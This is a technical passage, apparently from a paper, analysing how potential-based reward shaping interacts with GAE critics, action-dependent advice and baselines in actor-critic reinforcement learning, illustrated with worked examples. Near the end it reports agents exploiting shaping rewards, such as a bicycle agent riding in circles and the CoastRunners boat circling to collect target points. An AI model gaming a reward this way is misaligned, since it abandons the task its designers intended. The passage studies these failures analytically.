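Schulman and colleagues' conditions for an unbiased advantage estimate therefore apply directly. When λ < 1, the critic must be correct, and V_r + Φ is not. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, and they attributed this to λ adding little bias when the value function is reasonably accurate. That reasoning fails here because, even if the critic predicts r perfectly, the advantage contains an error as large as the designer chose to make Φ.

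"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" interprets GAE as reward shaping with the critic as the potential, combined with a steeper discount γλ. This discount loses no signal when the potential is V_r. When the potential is V_r + Φ, part of an action's effect appears as a gain in the first step and an equal loss later, so the steeper discount keeps the gain and shrinks the loss.

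An n-step estimate has a simpler residual because its shaping terms sum to −Φ(s_t) + γ^nΦ(s_{t+n}), which contains only one future potential. The weight on that potential, γ^n, shrinks slowly as n grows. With γ = 0.99, it falls from 0.99 at one step to 0.90 at ten. The bias falls faster if the current action soon stops affecting the agent's state.

### A choice between two paths

The residual can reverse a decision, as in the following example. Let γ = 0.9. From a starting state s, action a leads to state x and action b leads to state y. Neither move earns a true reward. Leaving x ends the episode with a reward of 1, and leaving y ends it with a reward of 2. The potential is 3 at x and zero at s, y and the terminal state.

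The true action values are 0.9 for a and 1.8 for b, so b is better. Shaping adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward for moving to x and subtracts 3 when the agent leaves x. The advantage for a weights the later term by γλ, which makes it −2.7λ. Shaping therefore adds 2.7(1−λ) to the advantage for a and nothing to the advantage for b. The next table shows the expected advantages plus V_r(s), which are the values the actor in effect compares.

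| λ | Action a | Action b | Action the actor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | a |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.8 | a |
| 2/3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Neither; the average update is zero |
| 0.95 | 1.035 | 1.8 | b |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | b |

The gap between the two columns doesn't depend on the current policy, so when λ is below 2/3, a softmax actor moves steadily towards always choosing action a, and its true return falls towards 0.9. More data or a better critic wouldn't help, because the critic is already exact.

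The actor does not maximise the shaped objective either. Under r + F, action a is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 0.9 and action b is worth 1.8. The invariance theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds, and b is optimal for both rewards. The actor learns a because its updates follow neither objective's gradient.

The example supports the earlier objection to *PROMPTMINER*, which relies on the invariance theorem even when the critic is unshifted. If the critic then learns r + F, its error of Φ fades, but by that time the actor may have almost stopped trying b and may take a long time to recover. If the critic keeps learning r, the actor permanently learns the wrong action.

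The scale of the potential also matters when the shaping does not cancel. In *PROMPTMINER*, the true reward is the similarity between a generated image and the target, which is at most 1. The potential is ten times the similarity between the unfinished prompt and the target, so a word that raises that similarity by 0.1 raises the potential by 1, the maximum true reward. With a true-reward critic and a low λ, this potential would dominate the actor's update.

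Many accounts of potential-based shaping state the conditions for policy invariance without mentioning the critic. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives zero potential in terminal states as the only requirement in finite episodes. This is correct about which policies are optimal, but in the two-path problem, which meets the requirement, the actor still learns the worse action at any λ below 2/3.

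### How large the residual is at common settings

The factor 1 − λ suggests that a λ near 1 makes the residual negligible. That is true only if the action changes the potential briefly. The weights on all future potentials add up to

γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ)

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the total weight on future potentials is 0.83, compared with 0.99 at λ = 0. An action that raises the potential by one point gains 0.05 in its advantage if the rise lasts a single step, and 0.83 if it lasts indefinitely. A higher λ mostly moves the weight to later states, and the total falls sharply only when 1 − λ is small compared with 1 − γ.

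A plain bonus of γ(1−λ)Φ(s′) for reaching each state s′, added before GAE with the same critic, would give exactly the same B_λ as potential-based shaping, apart from the baseline. With a true-reward critic, potential-based shaping therefore acts as a reward for being in high-potential states, which is the kind of reward it was designed to replace.

Such a reward can make an agent linger near its goal. Suppose the robot is in the delivery room, where it can deliver the parcel for a reward of 10 or wait one step and choose again. The room has a potential of 5 and the terminal state has a potential of zero. Delivering at once is best, but shaping subtracts 5 points when the robot delivers. If the robot waits, shaping subtracts only 0.05 and the larger loss is postponed.

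With full returns, waiting gains nothing from the shaping. The loss of 5 shrinks by a factor of γ per step, and the extra 0.05 per step makes up the difference exactly. With a true-reward critic the loss shrinks by γλ instead, so postponing it pays. Let the robot deliver with probability q at each step, and let V_r be exact for that policy. The expected advantage of waiting minus that of delivering is

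−10(1−γ)/(1−γ(1−q)) + 5γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ(1−q))

The first term is the true loss from delay and the second is the residual. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the difference is positive when q is near 1 and negative when q is near 0. A robot that always delivers therefore learns to wait, while one that rarely delivers learns to deliver more often. The two effects balance at q ≈ 0.023, where the robot waits about 42 steps on average and its true expected return from the room is about 7.0 instead of 10.

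The potential in this example is half the goal reward, and every condition of the invariance theorem holds. With these values of γ and λ, immediate delivery stops being stable once the room's potential exceeds about 2. The robot never delivers if the potential exceeds about 12.

### When the residual only rescales the advantage

One choice of potential leaves the preferences between actions intact. Suppose the only true reward comes at the final step, n steps after the current action, and n is the same for every action in the state. Let Φ = cV_r, a positive multiple of the current policy's true value function. Each shaping term is then

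F = c[γV_r(s′) − V_r(s)] = c(δ − r)

where δ is the TD error for the true reward. Summed with powers of γλ, the TD errors average to A_r(s,a). The single reward has the weight (γλ)^n in the sum and γ^n in the action value, so its average is λ^nQ_r(s,a). Writing Q_r as A_r + V_r gives

B_λ(s,a) = c(1−λ^n)A_r(s,a) − cλ^nV_r(s)

The last term is a baseline, so shaping only multiplies the true advantage by 1 + c(1−λ^n). At c = 1 and λ = 0.95, the multiplier is 1.40 ten steps before the end and 1.05 one step before it, so early decisions get larger updates. A tabular softmax policy keeps the same stationary points, but when states share parameters, the unequal multipliers can change how the policy trades off one state against another.

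The condition on episode length is essential. Let γ = 1 and suppose two routes both lead to a reward of 1, one after one more step and the other after three. The routes are equally good, but at λ = 0.95, shaping contributes −0.95c for the short route and −0.86c for the long one, so the actor learns to take the longer route.

The potential must also change with the current policy. Bahrpeyma reviews methods that use the agent's changing value estimate as the potential. These methods come close to the harmless case if the estimate predicts the true reward. Using a value function for a different policy changes more than the scale of the advantage.

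A method for training language models on mathematics problems shows both possibilities. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, treat each line of a solution as an action and the text so far as the state. The true reward is 1 for a correct final answer. A second model, the prover μ, measures progress: A^μ is the change in the prover's chance of finishing correctly from before the line to after it. The actor's weight is

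Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a)

Adding a line to a text is deterministic and there is no discounting, so A^μ equals V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s). This is a potential-based term with the prover's value function as the potential. The actor receives it for one step only, added to an unshaped estimate of the true value. The expected update is therefore the same as with a true-reward critic at λ = 0.

Setlur and colleagues point out that if the prover is the model being trained, the progress term adds nothing to training on outcomes alone, because the weight becomes (1+α)A^π plus a baseline. With a different prover, the update favours steps that help the prover succeed. The method is designed to do this, and reinforcement learning with it was more than 6% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone. If the method also credited each step with all later progress, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus V^μ(s),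 and the prover would no longer affect the average update.

### Terminal states

The cancellation at λ = 1 relied on a final potential of zero. If terminal states have nonzero potential, the full return contains γ^{T−t}Φ(s_T), and the agent's actions influence both which terminal state it reaches and when. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) calls this term implicitly action-dependent for that reason. In the two-path problem, if leaving x leads to a terminal state with a potential of 3, action a gains 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 at λ = 1 and beats b by 3.33 to 1.8.

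A different critic would not correct this error, because action a is better under r + F and an actor with a shaped-reward critic would learn it too. Here the shaping has changed the problem, whereas in the original two-path problem the error came from the advantage estimate.

Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential c is not always safe either. The proof by Gupta and colleagues allows any constant c and treats the resulting term, c times a power of γ, as a baseline. The exponent depends on the episode's length, so this step is valid only if the current action cannot affect that length or if γ = 1. Otherwise, a positive c rewards ending the episode early. They go on to use c = 0, which avoids the problem.

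*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues against setting terminal potentials to zero. If only the goal earns a reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close the agent came. The agent then gets no lasting encouragement to explore near the goal. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode. This gives the agent more guidance, but the designer can no longer assume that the best policy under shaping is best for the task.

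With a true-reward critic, even a potential that equals a constant c in all non-terminal states and zero in terminal ones introduces a bias. Because the shaping is equivalent to a plain bonus, it has the same effect on the actor as a reward of γ(1−λ)c for each step that doesn't end the episode. This favours long episodes if c is positive and short ones if c is negative. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the shaping raises the advantage of an action that keeps the episode going indefinitely by 0.83c relative to one that ends it at once.

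Designers have reason to use such constants, which can be large. Müller and Kudenko recommend shifting the potential of all non-terminal states to offset the task's ordinary step reward and the initial action values. For a task with a reward of −1 per step, initial values of zero and γ = 0.99, their formula lowers those potentials by 100. They tested the shift with methods that learn action values from the shaped reward, and they warn that it can distort incentives around terminal states early in training. With a true-reward critic, the distortion would last throughout training and give the actor an advantage of about 83 points for ending the episode, however it ends.

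### Truncated rollouts

When training code cuts a rollout short, the potential at the cut acts as a terminal potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the shaped return over H steps as the true return plus γ^HΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_0). Because the policy influences s_H, maximising the shaped return differs from maximising the true return.

When PPO bootstraps from the critic's value at the cut, the shaping that remains after cancellation depends on the critic and on how the code handles the potential at the cut. The next table gives this remainder at λ = 1 for an action n steps before the cut, ignoring baselines.

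| Critic has learned | Potential at the cut | Residual in the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| V_r | Kept | +γ^nΦ(s_{t+n}) |
| V_r | Set to zero | None |
| V_r − Φ | Kept | None |
| V_r − Φ | Set to zero | −γ^nΦ(s_{t+n}) |

A shaped-reward critic's estimate already subtracts the final potential, so the code must leave that potential in the shaping reward. With a true-reward critic, the potential remains unless the code removes it. Müller and Kudenko advise setting the potential to zero before a truncation as well as in terminal states. This is correct for a true-reward critic and for code that treats the truncation as the end of the episode. It would introduce an error if the critic has learned V_r − Φ and the code uses its value at the truncation.

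For code that treats truncated episodes as finished, *PROMPTMINER* describes the leftover boundary term as useful extra feedback that does not change the optimal policy. The two-path problem is a counterexample if episodes are truncated after the first step. At that point neither action has earned a true reward, but *a* has gained 2.7 from shaping and *b* has gained nothing, so the actor learns to choose *a* even though λ = 1.

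When λ is below 1, a cut adds to the existing residual. With a true-reward critic and an unchanged potential, the state at the cut has the weight γ(γλ)^(n−1). The weights of earlier states are smaller because they include a factor of 1 − λ. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run using PPO with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and rollouts of 24 steps. With a true-reward critic, those settings would give the state at the cut a weight of 0.24 in the first action's advantage, nearly five times the largest weight of any other future state.

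Jeon and colleagues also departed from the standard formula in a way that matters for any critic. They found that the discount inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they used F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and kept γ = 0.99 elsewhere. They acknowledge that this technically sacrifices policy invariance. Summed over a full return, the modified terms leave

−Φ(s_t) + (1−γ) Σ_{k≥1} γ^(k−1) Φ(s_{t+k})

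The weights on future potentials add up to 1, so an action that permanently raises the potential by one point adds one point to the return. A shaped-reward critic learns to predict this gain but does not remove it. With a true-reward critic, γλ replaces γ in these weights, and they still add up to 1 for every λ.

In experiments with ten runs per method, the modified shaping gave slightly higher returns than training without shaping, and less than half the variance between runs. The potentials rewarded an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical joints. Policies trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward, and shaping corrected this. A shaping term that cancelled exactly would not change which gait is optimal. The improvement may come from faster or more reliable learning, but the uncancelled reward for good posture could also have contributed.

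## Potentials that depend on the action

A state potential can mark a room as promising, but it can't recommend turning left. A potential Φ(s,a) that depends on both the state and the action can. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed two forms of shaping from such potentials in 2003, and Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, adapted both to actor-critic methods:

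- look-ahead advice, F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the agent's next action;
- look-back advice, F = Φ(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(s₋,a₋), where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action.

The 1999 invariance theorem covers neither form, because it assumes a potential that depends on the state alone.

### Look-ahead advice biases the gradient even with full returns

If terminal potentials are zero, the discounted look-ahead terms from time t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t,a_t). Unlike the −Φ(s_t) that a state potential leaves, this remainder depends on the current action, so it isn't a baseline. At λ = 1 the bias is

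bias = −Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Φ(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s)
= −Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a Φ(s,a) ∇π_θ(a|s)

The inner sum in the second line is the direction that raises the average potential of the policy's actions in state s. Because of the minus sign, the update pushes the actor away from the actions the designer recommended.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer correctly recommends turning left by giving that action a potential of 3 and everything else a potential of zero. The shaped return is 9 − 3 = 6 for left and still 7.2 for right. If the robot turns each way half the time, the mean update is ½ × ½ × 6 − ½ × ½ × 7.2 = −0.3, compared with 0.45 without the advice. The robot therefore learns to turn right, as it would with any potential above 1.8 for turning left.

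An agent that learns action values can easily undo this by adding Φ(s,a) back to its shaped values, Q_r(s,a) − Φ(s,a), before choosing the best action. An actor draws actions directly from its policy, so it has no step at which to add Φ(s,a) back. Xiao and colleagues point out that the optimal policy under r is also hard to recover afterwards if it is stochastic, as it can be when an agent can't tell two states apart.

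With look-ahead advice, the actor doesn't follow the gradient of J_{r+F} at λ = 1 either, because the shaping reward for one step depends on the action at the next. Suppose the robot first drives down a corridor to the junction. If it then turns left, it gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the corridor step and loses 3 for the turn. The two amounts cancel when discounted to the start, so turning left is still best under r + F. But the return that weights an action includes only rewards from that step onwards. The return for the left turn therefore includes the loss of 3 but not the 2.7, which is credited to driving down the corridor.

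### Adding the potential back in the actor's step

The obvious remedy is to add Φ(s_t,a_t) to the weight on the score. In REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that waits for the end of the episode and uses full returns, this achieves nothing. The shaped return is

G_t + γ^{T−t}Φ(s_T,a_T) − Φ(s_t,a_t)

where G_t is the true return. Adding the potentials back restores G_t exactly, on every trajectory, so the agent learns as if it had received no advice.

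Xiao and colleagues therefore use a one-step actor-critic. With look-ahead advice, each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent draws a_t from its policy and observes r_t and s_{t+1}.
2. It computes the TD error on the shaped reward, δ_t = r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t,a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), with a bootstrapped value of zero in terminal states.
3. It changes the actor's parameters by α_θ(δ_t + Φ(s_t,a_t))∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t), where α_θ is the actor's step size.
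4. It changes the critic's parameters in proportion to δ_t∇V(s_t), without the added potential.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm subtracts the critic's change. The equation in the paper's convergence proof has a plus sign, as in ordinary TD learning, so the minus is probably a misprint.

Because step 4 uses δ_t, the critic learns the shaped reward. An exact critic equals V_r(s) − Φ̄(s), where Φ̄(s) is the average of Φ(s,a) over the policy's actions. The actor's weight in step 3 then averages to A_r(s,a) + Φ̄(s). The second term is a baseline, so the correction works. Because the later TD errors average to zero, it also works with GAE at any λ, provided the code adds Φ(s_t,a_t) only once.

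Unlike in REINFORCE, the advice still affects learning, because the critic needs time to learn the shift. Until it does, nothing cancels the future potential γΦ(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}). After that, each update still contains γ[Φ(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) − Φ̄(s_{t+1})], which averages to zero but adds noise. State potentials don't add this noise once the critic has learned the shift.

The correction also changes which action the advice reinforces. Φ(s_t,a_t) drops out of the weight on a_t, leaving the potential of the next action. A recommendation to turn left at the junction therefore directly reinforces the preceding action, driving down the corridor, and not the left turn itself.

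### Why look-back advice seems to need no correction

In a task that never ends, the discounted look-back terms from time t onwards sum to −γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1}). This sum depends only on the previous state and action, so it acts as a baseline, and full returns give an unbiased policy gradient. An episode that ends needs an extra reward of −γ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) at termination. Without it, the return still includes the potential of the last action. The published algorithm doesn't include this reward.

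Xiao and colleagues argue that the one-step version needs no correction either. By analogy with look-ahead advice, the correction would add the average of γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1},a_{t−1}) given s_t. This term depends only on s_t, so adding it would not change the average update.

The argument is correct about that term, but it doesn't show that the update is unbiased. The TD error also contains +Φ(s_t,a_t), which the next step's shaping reward cancels. A one-step estimate includes this cancellation only if the critic predicts it, and a critic that receives only the state can't do so reliably unless the next state reveals which action the agent took.

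Consider a task with a single state and γ = 0.9. Action a gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 3, while action b gives a reward of 2 and has a potential of 0. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the critic's bootstrapped value is the same for both. The one-step update therefore compares 1 + 3 = 4 for a with 2 for b, and the actor learns to choose a. With full returns, the next shaping reward subtracts 3/0.9, which is worth 3 after discounting, so the actor correctly learns to choose b. A critic that also took the previous state and action as inputs would remove the error from the one-step update.

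### What changes if the critic learns only the true reward

A true-reward critic never learns the shift on which the look-ahead correction relies. After the code adds Φ(s,a) back, the shaping contributes

γ(1−λ) Σ_{k≥1} (γλ)^(k−1) E[Φ(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) | s, a]

This is the same residual that state potentials leave, except that the potential also depends on the action. In the earlier two-path problem, each middle state had only one action, so a state potential and an action potential are the same there. The actor therefore still learns the worse path at any λ below 2/3, with or without the correction.

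For look-back advice the contribution, apart from a baseline, is

(1−λ) Σ_{k≥0} (γλ)^k E[Φ(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) | s, a]

The sum now starts with the current action, so look-back advice has the same average effect as a plain bonus of (1−λ)Φ(s,a) at every step. The next table is for an exact true-reward critic and either an endless task or the final repayment. Its last column shows the robot's advantage for turning left minus its advantage for turning right, at λ = 0 and with a potential of 3 for turning left. Without advice, this difference is 1.8.

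| Advice | Added to the advantage at λ = 0 | Added at λ = 1 | Left minus right at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead, uncorrected | γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a) | −Φ(s,a) | −1.2 |
| Look-ahead, Φ(s,a) added back | γE[Φ(s′,a′)] | Nothing | 1.8 |
| Look-back | Φ(s,a) | Nothing | 4.8 |

Look-back advice is the only form that strengthens the recommended action, even when the recommendation is wrong. If the designer had given the potential of 3 to turning right, the difference would be 1.8 − 3(1−λ). The robot would then learn to turn right at any λ below 0.4, and further training would not correct this error.

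### The puddle grid and the mountain car

Xiao and colleagues compared both forms with state potentials and with an actor-critic that received no advice. All the critics learned the reward that the actor received.

The first task is a 10-by-10 grid with a row of puddle squares between the start and the goal. The agent must jump over the puddle, and in the main test a jump succeeds with probability 0.2. Each action gives a reward of -0.05, and reaching the goal gives 1,000. The agent can't tell two of the squares next to the goal apart, so the best policy there is random. The state potential is higher beyond the puddle. The action potential is large for moves that bring the agent closer to the goal, and its average over the five actions equals the state potential.

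With look-back advice, the agent learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes, compared with about 125 without advice. With the state potential, it learned only slightly faster than without advice. Look-ahead advice helped in the first few episodes, but learning then slowed, and the agent needed about as many episodes as it did without advice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of the next action can make a good current action look bad. Another likely reason is that Φ(s_t,a_t) cancels, which removes the direct reward for following the advice.

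The step sizes may also have favoured look-back advice. The actor's was 0.2 and the critic's 0.001, so the critic can't have learned much of the shaping within 25 episodes. In those episodes, look-back advice would have acted almost as a direct bonus for recommended actions, much as it does with a true-reward critic. The paper's convergence theorem, by contrast, assumes that the critic learns faster than the actor.

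In the second task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car earns 100 for reaching the goal and is penalized for the energy it uses, so a car that fails to find the goal learns to stay at the bottom. The state potential rises as the car moves towards the goal. The action potential is 1 if the car pushes in the direction in which it is already moving, and 0 otherwise. Xiao and colleagues trained neural networks with ten random seeds per method.

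| Advice | Runs that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| State potential | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Look-ahead | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Look-back | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Ten runs are too few to rank the first three methods. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.30 for the difference between look-ahead advice and no advice, so chance could easily explain it. For look-back against look-ahead advice, p ≈ 0.01, and this comparison is the fairest because both use the same potential. The state potential contains much less useful information, and it penalises the car for backing away from the goal, which the car has to do to build up speed.

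Pushing in the direction of motion is a nearly optimal policy for the mountain car problem, so a bias towards it does little harm. Neither experiment included misleading advice, so neither could show whether the actor would recover from it. The extended version, *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022), reports the single-agent comparisons with look-back advice only, because look-back advice doesn't require an estimate of the next action. It also adds a version of the method for teams.

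### Potentials learned during training

Misleading advice exposed a flaw in a related method. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) wanted to let designers write advice as any reward function. Their agent learns a second value function from the negative of that reward and uses it as a changing look-ahead potential. They claimed that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the potential starts at zero, so there would be nothing to add back.

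*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the remainder at time t is −Φ_t(s,a), which uses the potential's current value, not its initial value. On a two-by-two grid with advice to move away from the goal, the original method failed to learn the best route, even with more exploration. Adding Φ_t(s,a) back before choosing an action fixed this. But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice.

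Behboudian and colleagues attribute the slowdown to changes in the potential during training. If the advice is always positive, the potential becomes steadily more negative. The agent then adds back a lower value than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction counts against the recommended actions. These agents learned action values and had no separate actor, but a corrected actor with a changing potential could make the same error. Bahrpeyma finds limited guidance in the literature on how changing shaping signals interact with bootstrapping.

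### Corrected action-dependent baselines

Adding Φ(s,a) back to each sample isn't the only way to remove the bias from full returns. Another method keeps the action-dependent term and adds its average effect separately:

(Â − Φ(s,a)) ∇log π_θ(a|s) + ∇E_{a∼π}[Φ(s,a)]

The second term cancels the bias on average but not in each sample. This is a corrected action-dependent baseline, which several research groups have used to reduce variance. In their methods, the function is usually a learned estimate of the advantage or return rather than a designer's advice.

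In the robot example, the correction is 3 × ¼ = 0.75, which raises the mean update from −0.3 to the correct 0.45. The advice still isn't useful, because with the state baseline of 8.1, every update was already exactly 0.45. Adding the potential and its correction changes the updates to −0.30 for a left turn and 1.20 for a right turn, which keeps the mean the same but adds variance.

Learned functions have also brought little benefit. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) splits the variance of the policy gradient into three parts, due to the states visited, the choice of action in each state, and later events. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the second part. In a simulated humanoid trained with full returns, later events contributed far more variance than the choice of action, so even a perfect baseline would have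 helped little. With GAE, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the total variance, but a learned one gave about the same variance as a learned state baseline, and both gave much higher variance than the perfect one.

Earlier papers had reported large gains, so Tucker and colleagues examined the papers' code. One method, Q-Prop, divided the first term by its standard deviation in each batch but left the correction term unscaled. This introduced a bias, and the gain depended on it. When they scaled both terms, Q-Prop did no better than the standard algorithm it was meant to improve. Another paper had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but its critic fitted the data poorly, and a state baseline achieved a similar reduction. Tucker and colleagues obtained more consistent improvements by making the critic account for the time left in the episode. They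 suggest that action-dependent baselines might still help where a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step off a cliff.

The Q-Prop error is easy to repeat with look-ahead advice, because many PPO implementations also divide advantages by their standard deviation σ. If the code adds Φ(s,a) back after that division, (1 − 1/σ)Φ(s,a) remains in the actor's weight, which is three quarters of the potential when σ = 4. Adding Φ(s,a) before normalising avoids this error.

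## Where the actor settles under other shaping terms

In potential-based shaping, most terms cancel, so the residual has a simple formula. Ordinary bonuses and penalties don't cancel. For example, a robot that earns a small bonus each time it passes a checkpoint keeps that bonus whatever happens afterwards. The expected advantage is still A_r + B_λ, and the outcome of training depends on which policies this advantage leaves unchanged.

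### The equilibrium condition

With an exact true-reward critic, the average update to a tabular softmax policy's parameter θ_{s,a} is

d^π(s) π_θ(a|s) [Q_r(s,a) + B_λ(s,a) − M(s)]

where M(s) is the policy's average of Q_r + B_λ in state s. The update is zero if the policy never visits s, if it never takes a, or if the bracket is zero. A policy is therefore stationary when, in each visited state, all the actions in use have the same Q_r + B_λ.

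A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so an unused action is one whose probability has shrunk towards zero. Every deterministic policy meets the condition for being stationary, even the worst one, because it uses only one action in each state. A policy is stable only if no unused action has a higher Q_r + B_λ than the actions it uses. Without shaping, a delivery robot that always turns right is stationary but not stable. Turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 7.2, so even a small probability of turning left grows.

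The actor settles on a mixture of several actions only if the mixture is also stable. If one action becomes slightly more likely, its Q_r + B_λ must fall relative to the others, or the policy drifts away from the mixture.

These conditions describe an equilibrium rather than the optimum of a fixed reward, because Q_r and B_λ both depend on the policy. At λ = 0, the outcome resembles a game in which a separate player makes each decision and tries to maximise the true return from that point on plus the shaping term for the current step. Later players' choices affect this objective through the true return, but the objective excludes their shaping terms.

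The difference is clearest when the stable policy is a mixture of actions. If a mixed policy is optimal for a fixed reward, each action it uses is also optimal, so any other mixture of those actions is just as good. A fixed reward therefore never makes one mixture uniquely best, but an equilibrium can be one specific mixture. The robot that waited about 42 steps in the delivery room had settled at such a mixture.

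Gupta and colleagues illustrate the effect of a poor auxiliary reward with a vector field whose arrows lead to a fixed point away from the best policy. They assume that training converges to a fixed point, and they evaluate the combined reward by the true return there. This assumption may not hold, because for λ between 0 and 1 the actor's update is in general not the gradient of any objective.

### A loop that pays a bonus

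Suppose a task has one state and two actions. "Go" gives a true reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Loop" gives no true reward and returns to the same state, but the designer adds a bonus f to it. Let γ = 0.9 and f = 0.2. The best policy under the true reward is to choose "Go" immediately, for a return of 1.

Under r + F, looping forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. With a shaped-reward critic, "loop" is better than "go" whatever the current policy is, so the actor learns to loop forever and its true return falls to 0.

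With a true-reward critic, let p be the probability of "go". The true value of the state is

V_r = p/(1 − γ(1−p))

"Go" has a true action value of 1 and no shaping contribution. "Loop" has a true action value of γV_r. Its shaping contribution is f now plus γλ(1−p) times the same contribution at the next step, which gives

B_λ(loop) = f/(1 − γλ(1−p))

The two actions are equally good when 1 = γV_r + B_λ(loop). Since 1 − γV_r equals (1−γ)/(1 − γ(1−p)), this becomes

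(1−γ)/(1 − γ(1−p)) = f/(1 − γλ(1−p))

Cross-multiplying and solving for p gives

p = (1−γ)(1−γλ−f) / (γ(f − λ(1−γ)))

At λ = 0 the result is p = 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.444, and the true return is 0.889. This mixture is stable. If p falls, the state's true value falls too, so "loop" leads back to a less valuable state and p rises again. The reverse happens if p rises.

The formula holds when f lies between 1 − γ and 1 − γλ. A bonus below this range doesn't make up for the loss from a one-step delay, so the actor always goes. A bonus above it makes looping better even when the actor never goes. With f = 0.2, the bonus exceeds the upper limit when λ > 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889, and the true-reward critic then does not prevent looping.

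| λ | Probability of "go" | Average number of loops before "go" | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 1.25 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 2.9 | 0.778 |
| 0.8 | 0.074 | 12.5 | 0.444 |
| 0.95 | 0 | Endless | 0 |

At the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the range for f is only 0.01 to about 0.06. A bonus of 6% of the final reward would make the actor loop endlessly with either critic. If the code adds the bonus to the finished advantage instead, the λ = 0 formula applies whatever λ is used for the true reward.

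The choice of critic also affects how much return the actor loses as the bonus f grows. Both actors start to loop once f exceeds 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here. With a shaped-reward critic, the actor loses its entire return as soon as f passes this threshold. With a true-reward critic at λ = 0, it loses a fraction (f − (1−γ))/γ of its return, which increases gradually with f and is only about 1% at f = 0.11.

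### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known case of an agent looping to collect bonuses is the cyclist that rode in circles around its starting point in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The cyclist learned with Sarsa(λ), which estimates action values and has no separate actor. Those values include expected future bonuses, as a shaped-reward critic's values do. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agent learns to predict its shaping rewards, but not what would have happened with a true-reward critic.

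In Klassen's simplified bicycle example, every move loses 1 point and each move to the right earns a bonus of 3. Looping increases the total reward only because each move left makes another rewarded move right possible. With a true-reward critic and λ = 0, the advantage of moving left doesn't include that later bonus, so the incentive to loop disappears. Moving right earns the bonus immediately and brings the bicycle closer to the goal. For any policy that is certain to reach the goal eventually, moving right therefore has the higher expected advantage at every position, and the actor learns to ride straight to the goal.

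The loop can return at a higher λ. When a bicycle that always moves right is one move from the goal, finishing earns a last bonus of 3. Turning back takes two extra moves, which lose 2 points, but leads to two more bonuses, worth 3λ + 3λ² in the advantage. Turning back is better when these bonuses are worth more than 5 (the last bonus plus the 2 lost points), which requires λ above about 0.88. At λ = 0.95 they are worth 5.56, so riding straight to the goal is no longer stable.

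A designer can keep the bonus out of the critic only if they have written down a separate true reward. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions* describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets and not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But the game had no other reward, so a critic trained on its score would have learned to predict points from the targets. To use a true-reward critic, the designers would first have needed a reward for finishing the race.

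### Penalties and self-confirming policies

A true-reward critic can also cause a loss that a shaped-reward critic avoids. This happens in the loop task if a penalty of 0.2 for "go" replaces the looping bonus, perhaps because finishing uses energy. Going at once is still the best policy under r + F, since it earns 0.8 and endless looping earns 0. An actor with a shaped-reward critic learns to go at once.

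At λ = 0, an actor with a true-reward critic compares 1 − 0.2 for "go" with γV_r for "loop". This difference is the same as with the bonus, so the actor settles at the same mixture, with p = 0.444 and a true return of 0.889. It delays because looping avoids the penalty on the current step, and the critic's value omits the penalty that will still apply later.

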